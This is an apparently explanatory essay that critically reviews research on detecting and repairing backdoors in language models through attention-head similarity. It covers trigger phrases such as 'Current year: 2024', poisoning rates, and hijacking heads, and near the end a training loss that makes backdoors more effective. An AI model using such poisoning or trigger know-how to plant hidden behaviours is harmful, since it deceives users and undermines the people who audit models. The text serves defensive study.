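# Similar attention heads in language models: sign of a backdoor or product of ordinary training?

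## What does it mean for two parts of a model to be similar, and why would that suggest a backdoor?

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a language model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word or phrase. Without the trigger the model works as usual, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. One proposal for finding backdoors is to look inside the model while it runs. A model contains many parts that do the same kind of job, and if an unusual number of them start doing it in the same way, a backdoor may be the reason. But these parts also resemble one another in models that nobody has tampered with.

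### A backdoor in practice

A language model is a network trained on text to predict what comes next. Training adjusts its weights, a very large set of numbers that store what it has learned. An attacker who controls some of the training data can teach the model an extra rule. In *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of such attacks, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) put the phrase "Current year: 2024" in front of ordinary instructions and paired each one with a stock refusal. They then trained existing chat models further on a mixture of these examples and clean instructions with normal answers. A model with this backdoor lists novels when asked about influential novels, but apologizes and refuses when the phrase comes before the same question.

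The usual measure of a backdoor's effectiveness is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Li and colleagues report a rate of 93.33% for Meta's Llama-2-13B-Chat, where the chosen output is a refusal. The poisoned model refused only 0.45% of instructions without the trigger phrase. Before poisoning, the model refused 0.13% of instructions with the phrase, so the phrase itself does not provoke refusals. The same method was less effective on three smaller models, with success rates of only 45 to 58%.

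A good attack also leaves accuracy on untriggered inputs unchanged, because the owner would notice a drop. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) explains that anyone hoping to find the trigger phrase by testing would have to guess it. Malware scanners do not help much either, because they look for malicious code. Microsoft stresses in the post introducing its own backdoor scanner that this kind of rule is stored in the weights.

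### Attention heads and attention maps

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give each earlier token and what information to copy from it.

The "how much" works as follows. For every token, the head uses its weights to compute two lists of numbers, a query and a key. It multiplies the query of token t with the key of token k, entry by entry, and adds up the products. A high total means that t should draw heavily on k. The head then rescales the totals so that they are all positive and sum to 1:

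α(t,k) = exp(q_t · k_k) / Σ_j exp(q_t · k_j)

Here j runs over t and every token before it. Many models also divide the products by a constant first. A head's attention map for a given input is the table of these values. Its rows correspond to the tokens that draw, and its columns to the tokens they can draw on.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, so one input produces 144 attention maps, or 10,296 pairs to compare. With that many pairs, some maps will probably look alike on any input.

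The similarity between two heads also depends on which rows of their attention matrices one compares. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed head similarity as a sign of a backdoor in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, presented at AAAI 2026. They use the rows for the tokens that the model generates and the columns for the prompt, because the trigger is in the prompt and the attacker's output is in the answer. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that in their poisoned models the trigger tokens attend to one another while the rest of the prompt puts very little weight on them. Heads could therefore agree on the trigger in the rows of the answer and ignore it in the rows of the question.

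### Two explanations for heads that agree

Jin and colleagues attribute the similarity to the trigger. In their account, an ordinary prompt contains many pieces of information that bear on the answer, and different heads pick up different pieces. A trigger, which they call the "simplest and most direct" cue, determines the answer almost by itself, so many heads concentrate their attention on the same few tokens and their attention maps become similar.

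This fits what researchers know about shortcut learning, the tendency of networks to rely on a simple cue that happens to predict the answer in the training data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats backdoors as close relatives of shortcuts, since an input with the trigger gets the attacker's label whatever else it contains. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports direct evidence that attention moves towards triggers. In backdoored copies of BERT, an older language model, the trigger tokens received much more attention than the other tokens, and clean models showed no such gap. That result concerns average attention weight, though, and a few heads can produce a high average without any change in the rest.

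Heads can also be alike because of the model's design and training, without any attacker. In *Leveraging Redundancy in Attention with Reuse Transformers*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) found many similar attention maps in models with no planted trigger. They traced the similarity mainly to training on natural data, since heads with random weights do not show it. Models also tend to put heavy attention on the first token of a text, which can make heads look alike. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) study this pattern, called the attention sink, in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* Developers also sometimes copy or share weights between parts of a model.

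A backdoor and ordinary training can both contribute to the similarity between heads in the same model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines triggers that make models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters switch to another language. Its analysis suggests that these triggers work through heads that already represent the output language. If a trigger uses heads that ordinary training had already made similar, some of their similarity under the trigger comes from that training.

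There is a further complication, which I think matters more.

A model can learn a shortcut from ordinary data without an attacker. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes such "natural backdoors" in models of computer code, where the model relies on particular tokens because clean but unbalanced data made them predictive. If a strong cue makes heads converge, a natural cue should too. Evidence that a cue caused the convergence would therefore not show whether anyone planted the cue.

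### Putting a number on similarity

Jin and colleagues use cosine similarity. They write each map out as one long list, row after row, so that a block of 12 answer tokens by 20 prompt tokens becomes a list of 240 numbers. For two maps P and Q the score is

cos(P,Q) = Σ P_ij Q_ij / ( √(Σ P_ij²) · √(Σ Q_ij²) )

The score is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that never put weight on the same token in the same row. It cannot fall below 0 because attention weights are never negative.

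Bhojanapalli and colleagues use a different score, which starts from the total variation distance. For one row, take the absolute difference between the two heads' weights on each token, add these up and halve the sum. The similarity is 1 minus the average of that distance over all n rows:

S(A,A′) = 1 − (1/n) Σ_p ½ Σ_k |A_pk − A′_pk|

This has a simple reading: it is the share of their attention that the two heads place identically.

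The two scores can differ widely, because cosine squares the weights and so gives more weight to rows in which attention is concentrated. For example, in an answer of two tokens, both heads might put all their weight on the same prompt token in the first row. In the second row, one head might spread its weight evenly over ten tokens and the other over ten different ones. The total-variation similarity is then 0.50, because the heads match completely in one row and not at all in the other, but the cosine is 0.91.

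Two other measures in this literature do not use attention maps. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) measures how much the directions in which two heads read or write information overlap, on a scale from 0 to the number of dimensions a head has (64 in GPT-2 small). *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced centered kernel alignment for comparing networks. This method runs many inputs through two components and scores, from 0 to 1, how closely the components match in which inputs they represent as similar.

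### Similar on an input, or similar in the weights

An attention map depends on both the head and the input. Two heads with quite different weights can have the same map on one prompt, because the tokens they respond to happen to coincide there, and different maps on another. Weights don't change with the input, so an analysis of weights can describe a model as a whole, while results from particular sentences depend on the choice of sentences, as Yamagiwa and colleagues point out.

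If two heads in a backdoored model attend similarly only when the trigger is present, comparing their attention maps will reveal the similarity only on inputs that contain the trigger. An investigator can compare the heads' weights without such an input, but the weights may not be similar even if the maps are.

Attention maps also show only where a head takes information from, not what it moves. Yamagiwa and colleagues separate the weights that determine each. Two heads can draw on the same token and copy different things from it, so we can't assume that removing one of two heads with identical maps would have little effect on the model.

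### A high level, or a rise

Suppose, using invented numbers, that heads A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.95 on a clean prompt, because both attend mostly to the first token, and 0.96 once someone adds a trigger. Heads C and D go from 0.30 to 0.90. A detector that flags every pair above 0.94 would flag A and B, whose similarity hardly changed, and miss C and D, whose similarity rose sharply.

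The rise in similarity is closer to what the trigger explanation predicts, but it is harder to measure. Measuring it requires the same prompt with and without the trigger, and a defender who does not know the trigger cannot make that pair. The defender can measure only the level of similarity on a single input.

### What one shared token does to the score

A small calculation shows how little it takes to reach a very high cosine. Two heads each put a share m of their attention on one token that they have in common. Each puts the remaining 1 − m on a token of its own, which the other head ignores. In a single row, the only product that is not zero comes from the shared token, so the top of the cosine formula is m². Each head's squared weights add up to m² + (1 − m)². Therefore

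cos = m² / ( m² + (1 − m)² )

The heads differ by 1 − m on each of the two unshared tokens. The total-variation distance is half the sum of these differences, or 1 − m, so the similarity is m.

Real heads often spread their leftover attention over more than one token. If each head spreads its 1 − m evenly over ten tokens of its own, the second term in the denominator falls to a tenth of its previous value, and the cosine rises again while the total-variation similarity stays at m.

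| Share on the common token (m) | Cosine, one other token each | Cosine, ten other tokens each | Total-variation similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.909 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.845 | 0.982 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.90 |

Jin and colleagues count pairs of heads with a cosine above 0.99. If each head attends to one other token, a pair passes that threshold at about m = 0.91. If each attends to ten others, the pair passes at about m = 0.76, even though nearly a quarter of each head's attention still goes to different tokens. So "more than 99% similar" would be a poor paraphrase of a cosine above 0.99.

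If two heads both concentrate their attention, a high cosine between their maps means that they share a target. (Two heads that spread their attention evenly over the whole prompt also have a cosine of 1, but they have no target.) The formula depends on m, not on which token receives it. The cosine is 0.988 whether two heads in a poisoned model put 0.9 of their attention on "2024" or two heads in a clean model put 0.9 on the first token of the prompt.

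## What did the study that found similar heads under a trigger measure?

Jin and colleagues counted how many pairs of heads have nearly the same attention map when a poisoned model processes its trigger, and compared that count with the one for ordinary text. They used the result to build a repair method that scores each head as safe or suspicious and retrains the suspicious ones. Most of the numbers in their paper concern the repair. They report the counts of similar heads in one chart and six numbers.

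### The models and the triggers

For the measurement they planted backdoors in Meta's Llama2 by three known methods:

- BadNets inserts a rare word, which here was "cf", "mn" or "bb".
- HiddenKiller adds no particular word. It rewrites the sentence to fit a grammatical template: a subordinate clause, a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. "When the plot slows, the actors carry it" would fit.
- CBA, short for composite backdoor attack, combines several pieces and activates only when all of them are present. The pieces here were "cf", "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024".

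Each attack poisoned 20% of the training examples. For SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, that was 1,384 of the 6,920 training examples. The attacker's chosen answer was "negative" on sentiment tasks and "World" on AG's News, where the model sorts news items into four topics. The study didn't test other poisoning rates, so it can't show whether heads would become as similar in a model with 1% poisoned data.

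These settings come from the appendix of the preprint, which appeared in November 2025. According to AAAI's record, the published version appeared in March 2026 in a special track on AI alignment. It has the same equations, tables and claims as the preprint, apart from small edits. It refers to the appendices but does not include them, so it lacks the poisoning rate and the settings of the safety score.

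### Which rows of the attention map

Jin and colleagues compare only the block of the attention map that has the answer tokens as rows and the prompt tokens as columns. A model like Llama2 predicts its first answer token while it processes the last prompt token, whose row is outside the block as their formula defines it. The block's first row shows where the heads attend while the model predicts the second answer token. If the whole answer is "World", and "World" is a single token, the model has predicted the label before the measured rows begin. (Their software may count rows differently from their formula.) This affects longer answers less, such as a refusal of several sentences, because the model predicts most of their tokens inside the block.

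BERT, one of the three models used to test the repair, doesn't generate text. It has no answer-to-prompt block, so the similarity result cannot apply to it in this form.

### Six percentiles

The chart shows the share of pairs of heads with a cosine above 0.99, on clean and on triggered inputs. The caption's "heads" must mean pairs of heads, as in the text, because a cosine compares two heads. The table below gives the 99th percentile, the value that 1% of the cosines exceed. Its last row is calculated by subtraction.

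| 99th percentile of cosine similarity | BadNets | HiddenKiller | CBA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean samples | 0.9149 | 0.8854 | 0.9298 |
| Triggered samples | 0.9921 | 0.9717 | 0.9954 |
| Rise | 0.0772 | 0.0863 | 0.0656 |

The figure rises for all three attacks, and the lowest triggered value is well above the highest clean one. This pattern holds whether the trigger is a grammatical structure or words.

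The clean values are already high, though. Llama2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives 523,776 pairs of heads. If the percentile covers all of them, about 5,200 pairs in the BadNets model have a cosine similarity above 0.9149 on ordinary text. Jin and colleagues write that clean inputs do not produce the phenomenon, but their table supports only the weaker claim that the most similar pairs become even more similar when the trigger is present.

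The 0.99 threshold also works better for some attacks than for others. HiddenKiller has the largest rise of the three, but its 99th percentile on triggered inputs is 0.9717, so fewer than 1% of pairs pass 0.99 even when the trigger is present.

A percentile over pairs is a poor measure of how many heads are involved. A group of 103 heads that all resemble one another makes 5,253 pairs, which is 1% of the total. The triggered figures could therefore come from a tenth of the model's heads, while the rest behave as before, or from small clusters all over the network. Jin and colleagues refer to "certain attention heads", which is compatible with either explanation, but they do not report which heads these are or which layers they are in.

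In the simple case from the previous section, two heads share one token and each puts the rest of its attention on one token of its own. A rise in cosine from 0.9149 to 0.9921 then corresponds to a rise from 77% to 92% in the share of each head's attention on the shared token. Real maps are messier, but a rise of this size can occur between heads that already had something in common.

The table gives each percentile as a single number, with no spread over runs or inputs, although the repair results are averages of five runs. The spread matters because an alarm has to judge one input at a time, and two averages can be far apart even when many individual inputs overlap. The authors say they validated the phenomenon on three datasets, the third being IMDB, a set of film reviews, but they don't say which of them the table draws on. They also call the effect reproducible "across multiple models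 and settings", but the published figures cover only one base model and three of the eight attacks in the paper.

### Why they expected it to work on hidden triggers

The study contrasts its idea of heads converging on the trigger with an older defence called PURE, which removes heads that put an unusually large share of their attention on trigger words. PURE works well against single-word triggers. When the trigger is a sentence or a style, the attention spreads over many tokens, so no single token stands out. Two heads can still spread their attention in the same way, so comparing heads might catch triggers that a search for one dominant token misses.

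The repair results partly fit this reasoning. For BERT on the sentiment task, the BadNets attack has a success rate of 16.98% after repair with PURE, and HiddenKiller has a rate of 35.26%. The new method lowers these rates to 11.23% and 15.66%, respectively.

Jin and colleagues explain the similarity by what the heads attend to, but the cosine does not show this. Testing their explanation would require measuring how much of the shared attention falls on the trigger tokens, which they do not report. For HiddenKiller, it isn't even obvious which tokens would count, since the trigger is the order of the clauses.

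### The safety score

To avoid flagging harmless heads that happen to resemble each other, Jin and colleagues add a second ingredient to similarity, the head's importance. For head h in layer l they define it as

G(l,h) = average of | H · ∂L/∂H |

H is the head's output, and L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the right answer. The derivative gives the change in the loss for a small change in the head's output. Multiplying it by the output gives a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if the output were set to zero. The researchers divide G by its largest value in the model, so that importance runs from 0 to 1.

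Write s for a head's similarity to its closest match and g for its importance on this scale. The safety score is

S = 1 − [ α·s + (1 − α)·g ]

with α = 0.7. They call a head suspicious if S is below a threshold τ = 0.3 and safe if S is above 0.7. Everything in between is intermediate.

If a head's closest match has a cosine of 0.99 and the head's importance is 0.05 out of a maximum of 1, the similarity part is 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.693 and the importance part is 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. They add up to 0.708, so S is 1 − 0.708 = 0.292 and the head is classed as suspicious. If its importance were 0.01, the sum would be 0.696 and S would be 0.304, so the head would be classed as intermediate.

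In general a head is suspicious when g exceeds (7/3)(1 − s):

| Similarity to closest match (s) | Importance above which the head is suspicious |
| --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.023 |
| 0.95 | 0.117 |
| 0.915 | 0.198 |
| 0.80 | 0.467 |
| 0.57 or less | no value is enough |

A head with a near-twin is flagged unless its importance is below about 2.3% of the most important head's. At a similarity of 0.915, about the 99th percentile for the BadNets model on clean text, a head is flagged only if its importance reaches about 20% of the most important head's.

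The importance term is meant to keep harmless look-alikes out of the suspicious group, and it should do so for heads that do almost nothing. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, studied 14 public models and found that on average they could set more than 12% of heads to zero while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, within 1% of the original. The best sign of such a head was a small output. If H is close to zero, G usually is too, so the head stays out of the suspicious group however similar its map is to another head's.

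Harmless heads look more suspicious if they do some work. Two heads that do the same useful job have similar maps and a real influence on the answer, and the formula adds similarity (s) and importance (g) together. A head with s = 0.95 and g = 0.05 gets an intermediate score of 0.32. If its importance rises to 0.5, the score drops to a more suspicious 0.185. According to the paper, the score preserves heads that are critical for the clean task, but as the formula stands, importance can only make a head more suspicious.

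How many harmless heads this catches depends on how importance is distributed. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, used the same kind of gradient score on OPT-66B, a Meta model with 4,608 heads. They removed heads starting with the least important, and average accuracy over 14 tasks changed little until about 70% were gone. So most heads in a large model can be collectively unimportant. But this result depends only on how the heads rank, and a head in the bottom 70% can still score more than 2.3% of the maximum.

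The meaning of a high G also depends on which answer the loss L refers to. If L measures how well the model produces the attacker's output on a triggered input, a high G means that the head contributes to the attack, so it makes sense to count it against the head. If L measures how well the model produces the correct answer on clean text, a high G means that the model needs the head. Jin and colleagues define G for "a dataset" of inputs and labels but don't say which one. In their proposed use, the defender has one unlabelled input from a user and doesn't know whether it is poisoned.

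The similarity term also differs from the earlier measurement. The formula compares full attention maps, including the prompt rows, between heads in the same layer, although the accompanying text describes a comparison with any other head in the model. In a model like Llama2, the first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of the full map is identical in every head, and no two heads can have a similarity of 0.

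The study labels a head safe only if 0.7s + 0.3g is below 0.3. A head with no importance qualifies only if its cosine with its closest match is below 0.43, and the most important head in the model can never qualify. The safe heads are a strange model for the rest because they don't closely resemble any other head in their layer and have little influence on the answer.

### What the sweeps over α and τ add

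The authors tried other values of α and found the lowest attack success rates, after the whole repair, between 0.6 and 0.8. They conclude that similarity matters more than importance for judging a head. The effect of importance changes greatly within that range. With τ at 0.3, a head with a similarity of 0.99 needs an importance of 0.265 to become suspicious when α is 0.6, but only 0.023 when α is 0.7. When α is 0.8, every head with a similarity above 0.875 is suspicious regardless of its importance. The attack success rate stays low even then, so protecting harmless look-alikes evidently has little effect on it. In these tests, the authors did not count how many harmless look-alikes the method retrains by mistake.

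Varying the threshold τ gives similar evidence. As τ rises, the method sorts more heads into both the suspicious and safe groups, and the attack success rate falls steadily. For four of the five attacks, the gains shrink once τ passes 0.3. This pattern would be expected if the score correctly ranked the heads responsible for the backdoor, but also if retraining more heads weakened a backdoor regardless of which heads they were. The paper does not include a control that repairs an equal number of randomly chosen heads, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

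### How the repair works

The repair has two stages. In the first, alignment, Jin and colleagues run an input through the model and average the attention maps of all safe heads. They then train the suspicious heads to bring their own maps closer to this average, Ā, by reducing

L_align = Σ_h Σ_ij ( A^h_ij − Ā_ij )²

where h runs over the suspicious heads. The weights of the safe heads stay fixed in the meantime.

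The second stage is fine-tuning, a further short round of training, on a small number of clean samples. The learning rate is 2×10⁻⁴ for safe heads, 1×10⁻⁴ for intermediate heads and 5×10⁻⁶ for suspicious heads. The suspicious heads' rate is forty times lower than the safe heads' so that they don't relearn the backdoor. In the main text, the authors call the rates for safe and suspicious heads the best pair, but in the appendix attack success is lowest with 3×10⁻⁴ and 1×10⁻⁵. After fine-tuning, they check the model, sort the heads again if necessary and repeat.

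Alignment moves every suspicious head towards the same average map, so it makes the affected heads more alike, even though the method treats too much similarity as the symptom. If the training succeeded completely, all of these heads would have identical maps, and any two in the same layer would have a cosine of 1. They would then score as suspicious again unless their importance was zero. The training presumably stops far short of that point, and the paper gives no similarity figures for the repaired models. Still, the repair isn't designed to reduce similarity between heads, so its success can't count as evidence that this similarity keeps the backdoor working.

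### How well the repair works

The authors also ran each stage alone. The table gives selected attack success rates in percent. The VPI attack uses the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" as its trigger, and the sleeper-agent attack uses "Current year: 2024".

| Model, task and attack | Before | Both stages | Alignment only | Fine-tuning only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, sentiment, BadNets | 99.67 | 11.23 | 18.36 | 53.37 |
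| Llama2-7B, sentiment, BadNets | 88.73 | 25.61 | 23.41 | 56.17 |
| Llama2-7B, refusal, sleeper agent | 96.64 | 11.37 | 18.46 | 50.32 |
| Llama2-7B, sentiment steering, VPI | 86.31 | 24.57 | 30.14 | 68.79 |

Alignment accounts for most of the repair but lowers accuracy on clean text. In the BERT example, that accuracy is 92.65% before the repair, 83.39% after alignment alone, and 91.09% after the second stage is added. The authors suggest that suspicious heads carry information the model needs for its ordinary task and that alignment destroys some of it. If so, at least some of the suspicious heads were useful for that task, and the importance term was supposed to spare such heads.

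Fine-tuning alone, without any alignment, is less effective than the full method, but it still reduces the attack's success rate on BERT from 99.67% to 53.37%. The paper calls this reduction slight, which understates it. Part of the full method's success could therefore come from further training on clean data, which weakens many backdoors for reasons that don't require a theory about heads.

The method works less well against sentiment steering, where the backdoor changes the tone of a free-form answer instead of producing a refusal. Averaged over two models and three attacks, the attack success rate after repair is 21.5% for steering and 12.7% for refusals. The method beats the three other defences in all six comparisons on refusals, but in only one on steering. The authors guess that a steering trigger may influence word choice throughout the response without concentrating attention anywhere.

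That guess matters more for detection than for repair. A backdoor that doesn't concentrate attention unusually may not make heads unusually similar either, and a detector based on similarity would then miss it. Jin and colleagues do not give separate similarity figures for steering, so this remains open.

### What they compared with what

The two rows of the study's table are labeled "clean" and "backdoored" under the heading "samples", but according to the text below it, similarity is higher in backdoored models than in clean models. The labels describe an experiment that runs one poisoned model on two kinds of input. The text describes a different experiment, which compares a poisoned model with an unpoisoned one, ideally on the same input.

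The table almost certainly reports the first. Its caption refers to three models, one for each attack, and the chart's caption mentions only the backdoored model with clean and poisoned samples. The three clean values also differ, as expected if they came from three separately poisoned models. The AAAI version keeps the conflicting wording.

If that reading is right, the study does not report how similar the heads of an unpoisoned Llama2 are on the same triggered text. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* compares the amount of attention on trigger tokens in clean and backdoored BERT models, but not the similarity between their heads. Without such a comparison, some of the rise in similarity could come from the text itself. HiddenKiller rewrites the whole sentence, and CBA adds three unrelated fragments to it. Either change might affect the agreement between heads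 in any model. CBA prompts with only two of the three fragments could help test this, because they look much like the trigger but should not activate the backdoor. The paper has no similarity figures for such prompts.

The answers also differ between the two conditions, since a triggered prompt gets "negative" or a refusal and a clean prompt gets whatever is appropriate. The measured rows are those of the answer, so a different answer changes what they contain. On the sentiment tasks, using only clean reviews that the model already calls negative would hold the answer constant, but the paper does not describe doing this.

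*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025), a study of how models pick up a task from examples, looked at where heads attend on a prompt from SST-2, one of the datasets that Jin and colleagues use. In every model it tested, randomly chosen heads showed a clear attention sink on the first token, while the heads that mattered for the task put more of their attention on the last tokens. Jin and colleagues do not mention removing the first token before computing the cosine, or handling it in any other way.

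This leaves room for another explanation of the result. Some heads are active on one kind of text and idle on another, and an idle head tends to put most of its attention on the first token. If a trigger determines the answer, heads that would normally gather details from the review may become idle. They would then all attend to the first token, which would raise the cosine similarity between them even though none was attending to the trigger. The backdoor would still be the cause of the rise, but any input that makes the answer easy might have the same effect. Dropping the first column of each attention matrix and rescaling the rows would show how much of the rise remains.

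The study also proposes using similarity as an alarm in a working system. The system would measure how similar the heads are on every incoming prompt. If many heads suddenly became similar, it would treat the prompt as a possible trigger, use that prompt to pick out the suspicious heads, and retrain them. The defender needs access to the model's attention weights and gradients and a few clean samples, but doesn't need to know the trigger.

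The study doesn't specify how much similarity counts as abnormal, and it reports no false-positive rate for clean inputs or clean models. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right, does measure false positives. Using unpoisoned models, it sets its threshold on 50 clean prompts and counts false alarms on another 50. The false-positive rate would matter more than usual for the similarity alarm, because a false alarm starts a round of retraining on a model that may have nothing wrong with it, rather than just blocking a harmless prompt.

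## Do other studies find that triggers make components more alike?

Most other studies of where attention goes find that it shifts when a trigger is present. If many heads shift towards the same few tokens, their attention maps should become more alike, which is the effect that Jin and colleagues report. But the other studies measured attention to or from tokens, not similarity between heads, and heads can shift towards a trigger without becoming more alike. Studies that compare other things, such as the outputs of consecutive layers, find less similarity when a trigger is present.

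### Heads that a trigger takes over

Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers*, trained 1,300 copies of BERT that sort reviews into positive and negative, and 1,200 vision transformers, which apply the same attention mechanism to patches of an image. Half of the 2,500 models had a backdoor. The text triggers were characters, neutral words or phrases, and the image triggers were small patterns of pixels. Each attack poisoned 10 to 20% of the training data.

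The researchers wanted to know how often a trigger "hijacks" a head. For each row of the head's attention map, they found the token with the largest weight. The trigger hijacks the head on a given input if it is that token in more than a share α of the rows:

(1/n) Σ_i 1[ argmax_j A_ij = k ] > α

Here n is the number of tokens, k is the trigger's position, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. A head counts as a hijacking head if this happens on more than β inputs from a fixed set. For the IMDB and Yelp reviews, α was 0.4 and β was 15. For the other three data sets, α was 0.3 and β was 5.

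| Data set | Backdoored models with a hijacking head | Clean models with one | Hijacking heads per backdoored model | Per clean model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB (BERT) | 91.87% | 7.78% | 13.22 | 0.17 |
| Yelp (BERT) | 92% | 3% | 16.58 | 0.05 |
| SST-2 (BERT) | 75% | 10% | 6.33 | 0.20 |
| MNIST (vision) | 96.33% | 64.33% | 21.83 | 2.10 |
| CIFAR-10 (vision) | 99.33% | 17.67% | 7.95 | 0.24 |

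For text, the gap between backdoored and clean models is large and comes from hundreds of models of each kind, which is much better evidence than a few poisoned models with no clean ones for comparison. Hijacking affects a minority of heads. Each model has 96 heads (12 layers of 8), and in the average backdoored IMDB model about one in seven is a hijacking head.

That could still be enough to produce a result like the one Jin and colleagues found in the most similar 1% of pairs. If 13 heads all had nearly the same map, they would form 78 similar pairs out of 4,560, or 1.7%. The six heads of the average SST-2 model would form only 15 pairs, or 0.3%, so the 99th percentile might not change.

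The clean MNIST models are the exception, since nearly two thirds of them have a hijacking head. One possible reason is that MNIST images are handwritten digits on a plain black background, where any stamped patch stands out, even if the model never learned to respond to it. The clean MNIST models still have far fewer hijacking heads than the backdoored ones (2.10 against 21.83), so the number of heads separates the two groups better than whether a model has any.

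Lyu and colleagues also switched off the hijacking heads by setting all their weights to zero. In the vision transformers, the attack success rate fell by 55 percentage points on MNIST and 68 on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than 5. In the BERT models, the attack success rate fell by about 27 points on every data set, and accuracy on clean reviews fell by about 20. They conclude that the attack no longer works properly, but that is too strong for BERT, where the attack still succeeded about 70% of the time. The heads that the trigger takes over in BERT are evidently also used to classify clean reviews, since accuracy on those fell nearly as much as the attack success rate.

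### Why hijacked heads may not resemble one another

Two heads can meet the definition and still have quite different maps. If α is 0.4, the trigger might dominate one head in the first half of the rows and the other head in the second half. The two heads are guaranteed to overlap only when α is at least one half.

The largest weight in a row can also be small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two heads each put 0.2 of a row's attention on the trigger and 0.16 on each of five other tokens, and that these five are different for the two heads. The trigger has the largest weight in both, but the cosine similarity of the two rows is only 0.24:

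0.2² / (0.2² + 5 × 0.16²) = 0.04 / 0.168 ≈ 0.24

How much a trigger changes the similarity between heads also depends on what the heads attended to before it was inserted. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu's doctoral dissertation, measures this by following individual heads from a clean review to the same review with the trigger inserted. It calls a head "drifting" if the head's focus moves from some other token to the trigger. The dissertation's BERT models seem to be largely the same ones as in the hijacking study, since the attack success rates and accuracies match to two decimals on all three shared data sets. The two sets of results therefore come from one experiment and can't count as independent confirmation.

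On clean IMDB reviews, the average backdoored model already has many heads that focus on a single token:

| Usual focus of the head | Heads with this focus | Heads that drift to the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separators (commas, full stops, and the markers BERT adds around a text) | 47.34 | 13.91 |
| Strongly positive or negative words | 7.04 | 4.92 |
| Other words | 10.06 | 7.04 |

About half of the 96 heads focus on separators even without a trigger. Most of them still do when the trigger is present, and those that shift their attention are mainly in the last few layers.

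We can roughly estimate the possible effect on similarity by rounding the figures and assuming that no head appears in two rows of the table and that heads with the same target have similar maps. On these assumptions, 26 heads (14 + 5 + 7) shift to the trigger and make 325 similar pairs, but 14 heads also shift away from the separators.

The same movement towards the trigger can make a model's heads more or less alike overall, depending on where the heads attended before. If all 47 separator heads had attended to the same separator, and each of the two smaller groups had also shared a target, the movement would reduce the number of pairs with a common target from 1,147 to 857. If the separator heads had instead been spread evenly over four separators, the number would rise from 319 to 449.

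Jin and colleagues found that similarity rose, so their Llama2 models may be closer to the case where heads had various targets. They also compared only the rows of the answer, which BERT does not have. Knowing how often separator heads share a target would settle the question for BERT, but the dissertation does not report it.

The dissertation also reports a fall in entropy. Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention, so a fall means attention has become more concentrated. The result is consistent across four data sets and all three types of head, but it covers only heads already selected because they drift, so it provides little evidence about the rest of the model.

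Another part of the dissertation uses the finding to build a stronger attack. It adds a term to the training objective, the Trojan Attention Loss, that rewards some heads for concentrating on the trigger. Attacks then succeed more often at almost every poisoning rate, and several known attacks reach nearly 100% success in all the settings tested. This suggests that concentrated attention helps a model learn the backdoor and is not just a side effect. However, the average entropy over all heads looks similar across the backdoored models, with or without the extra term. An attack that needs only a few heads can leave this average nearly unchanged.

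### Does any inserted word have this effect?

An odd word in a review might attract attention simply because it is odd. To test this, Lyu and colleagues inserted a randomly chosen word that was not the trigger into the same clean samples, as a placebo. They then ran the samples through both clean and backdoored models in three versions: unchanged, with the placebo and with the trigger.

They measured the average attention distance, the distance between a token and the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention. In clean models, this distance was similar for clean samples, samples with harmless insertions, and samples with the trigger. In backdoored models, it rose sharply when the trigger was present, especially in the deeper layers, but was similar for the other two kinds of input. They found this pattern on all five data sets.

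The study by Jin and colleagues lacks this sort of comparison. The trigger's text does not produce the effect in clean models, and other inserted text does not produce it in backdoored ones, so the effect must come from the link the backdoored models learned between the trigger and the attacker's answer.

The authors interpret the longer distance as a sign that backdoored models gather more information from the whole input. A simpler reading is that the head collects information from a single token, the trigger, which happens to be far from most of the others. If every token in a 21-token sentence draws on a trigger at the start, the average distance is 10, compared with 1 for a head that draws on neighbouring tokens.

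Attention distance also doesn't measure head similarity, because two heads can both attend to distant tokens without attending to any of the same ones. Lyu and colleagues give results with harmless insertions only for attention distance, not for the shares of models with hijacking heads. These results don't show how similar the heads would be under a placebo trigger.

A placebo also must not activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of their trigger's tokens and found that parts of a trigger often activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token did so about half the time. Backdoored copies of Llama-3.1-8B responded at high rates to three or more of the five tokens. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even words chosen to differ from the original trigger can produce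 harmful answers in backdoored models. Anyone using a placebo therefore needs to check the model's output as well as its attention.

### The double triangle

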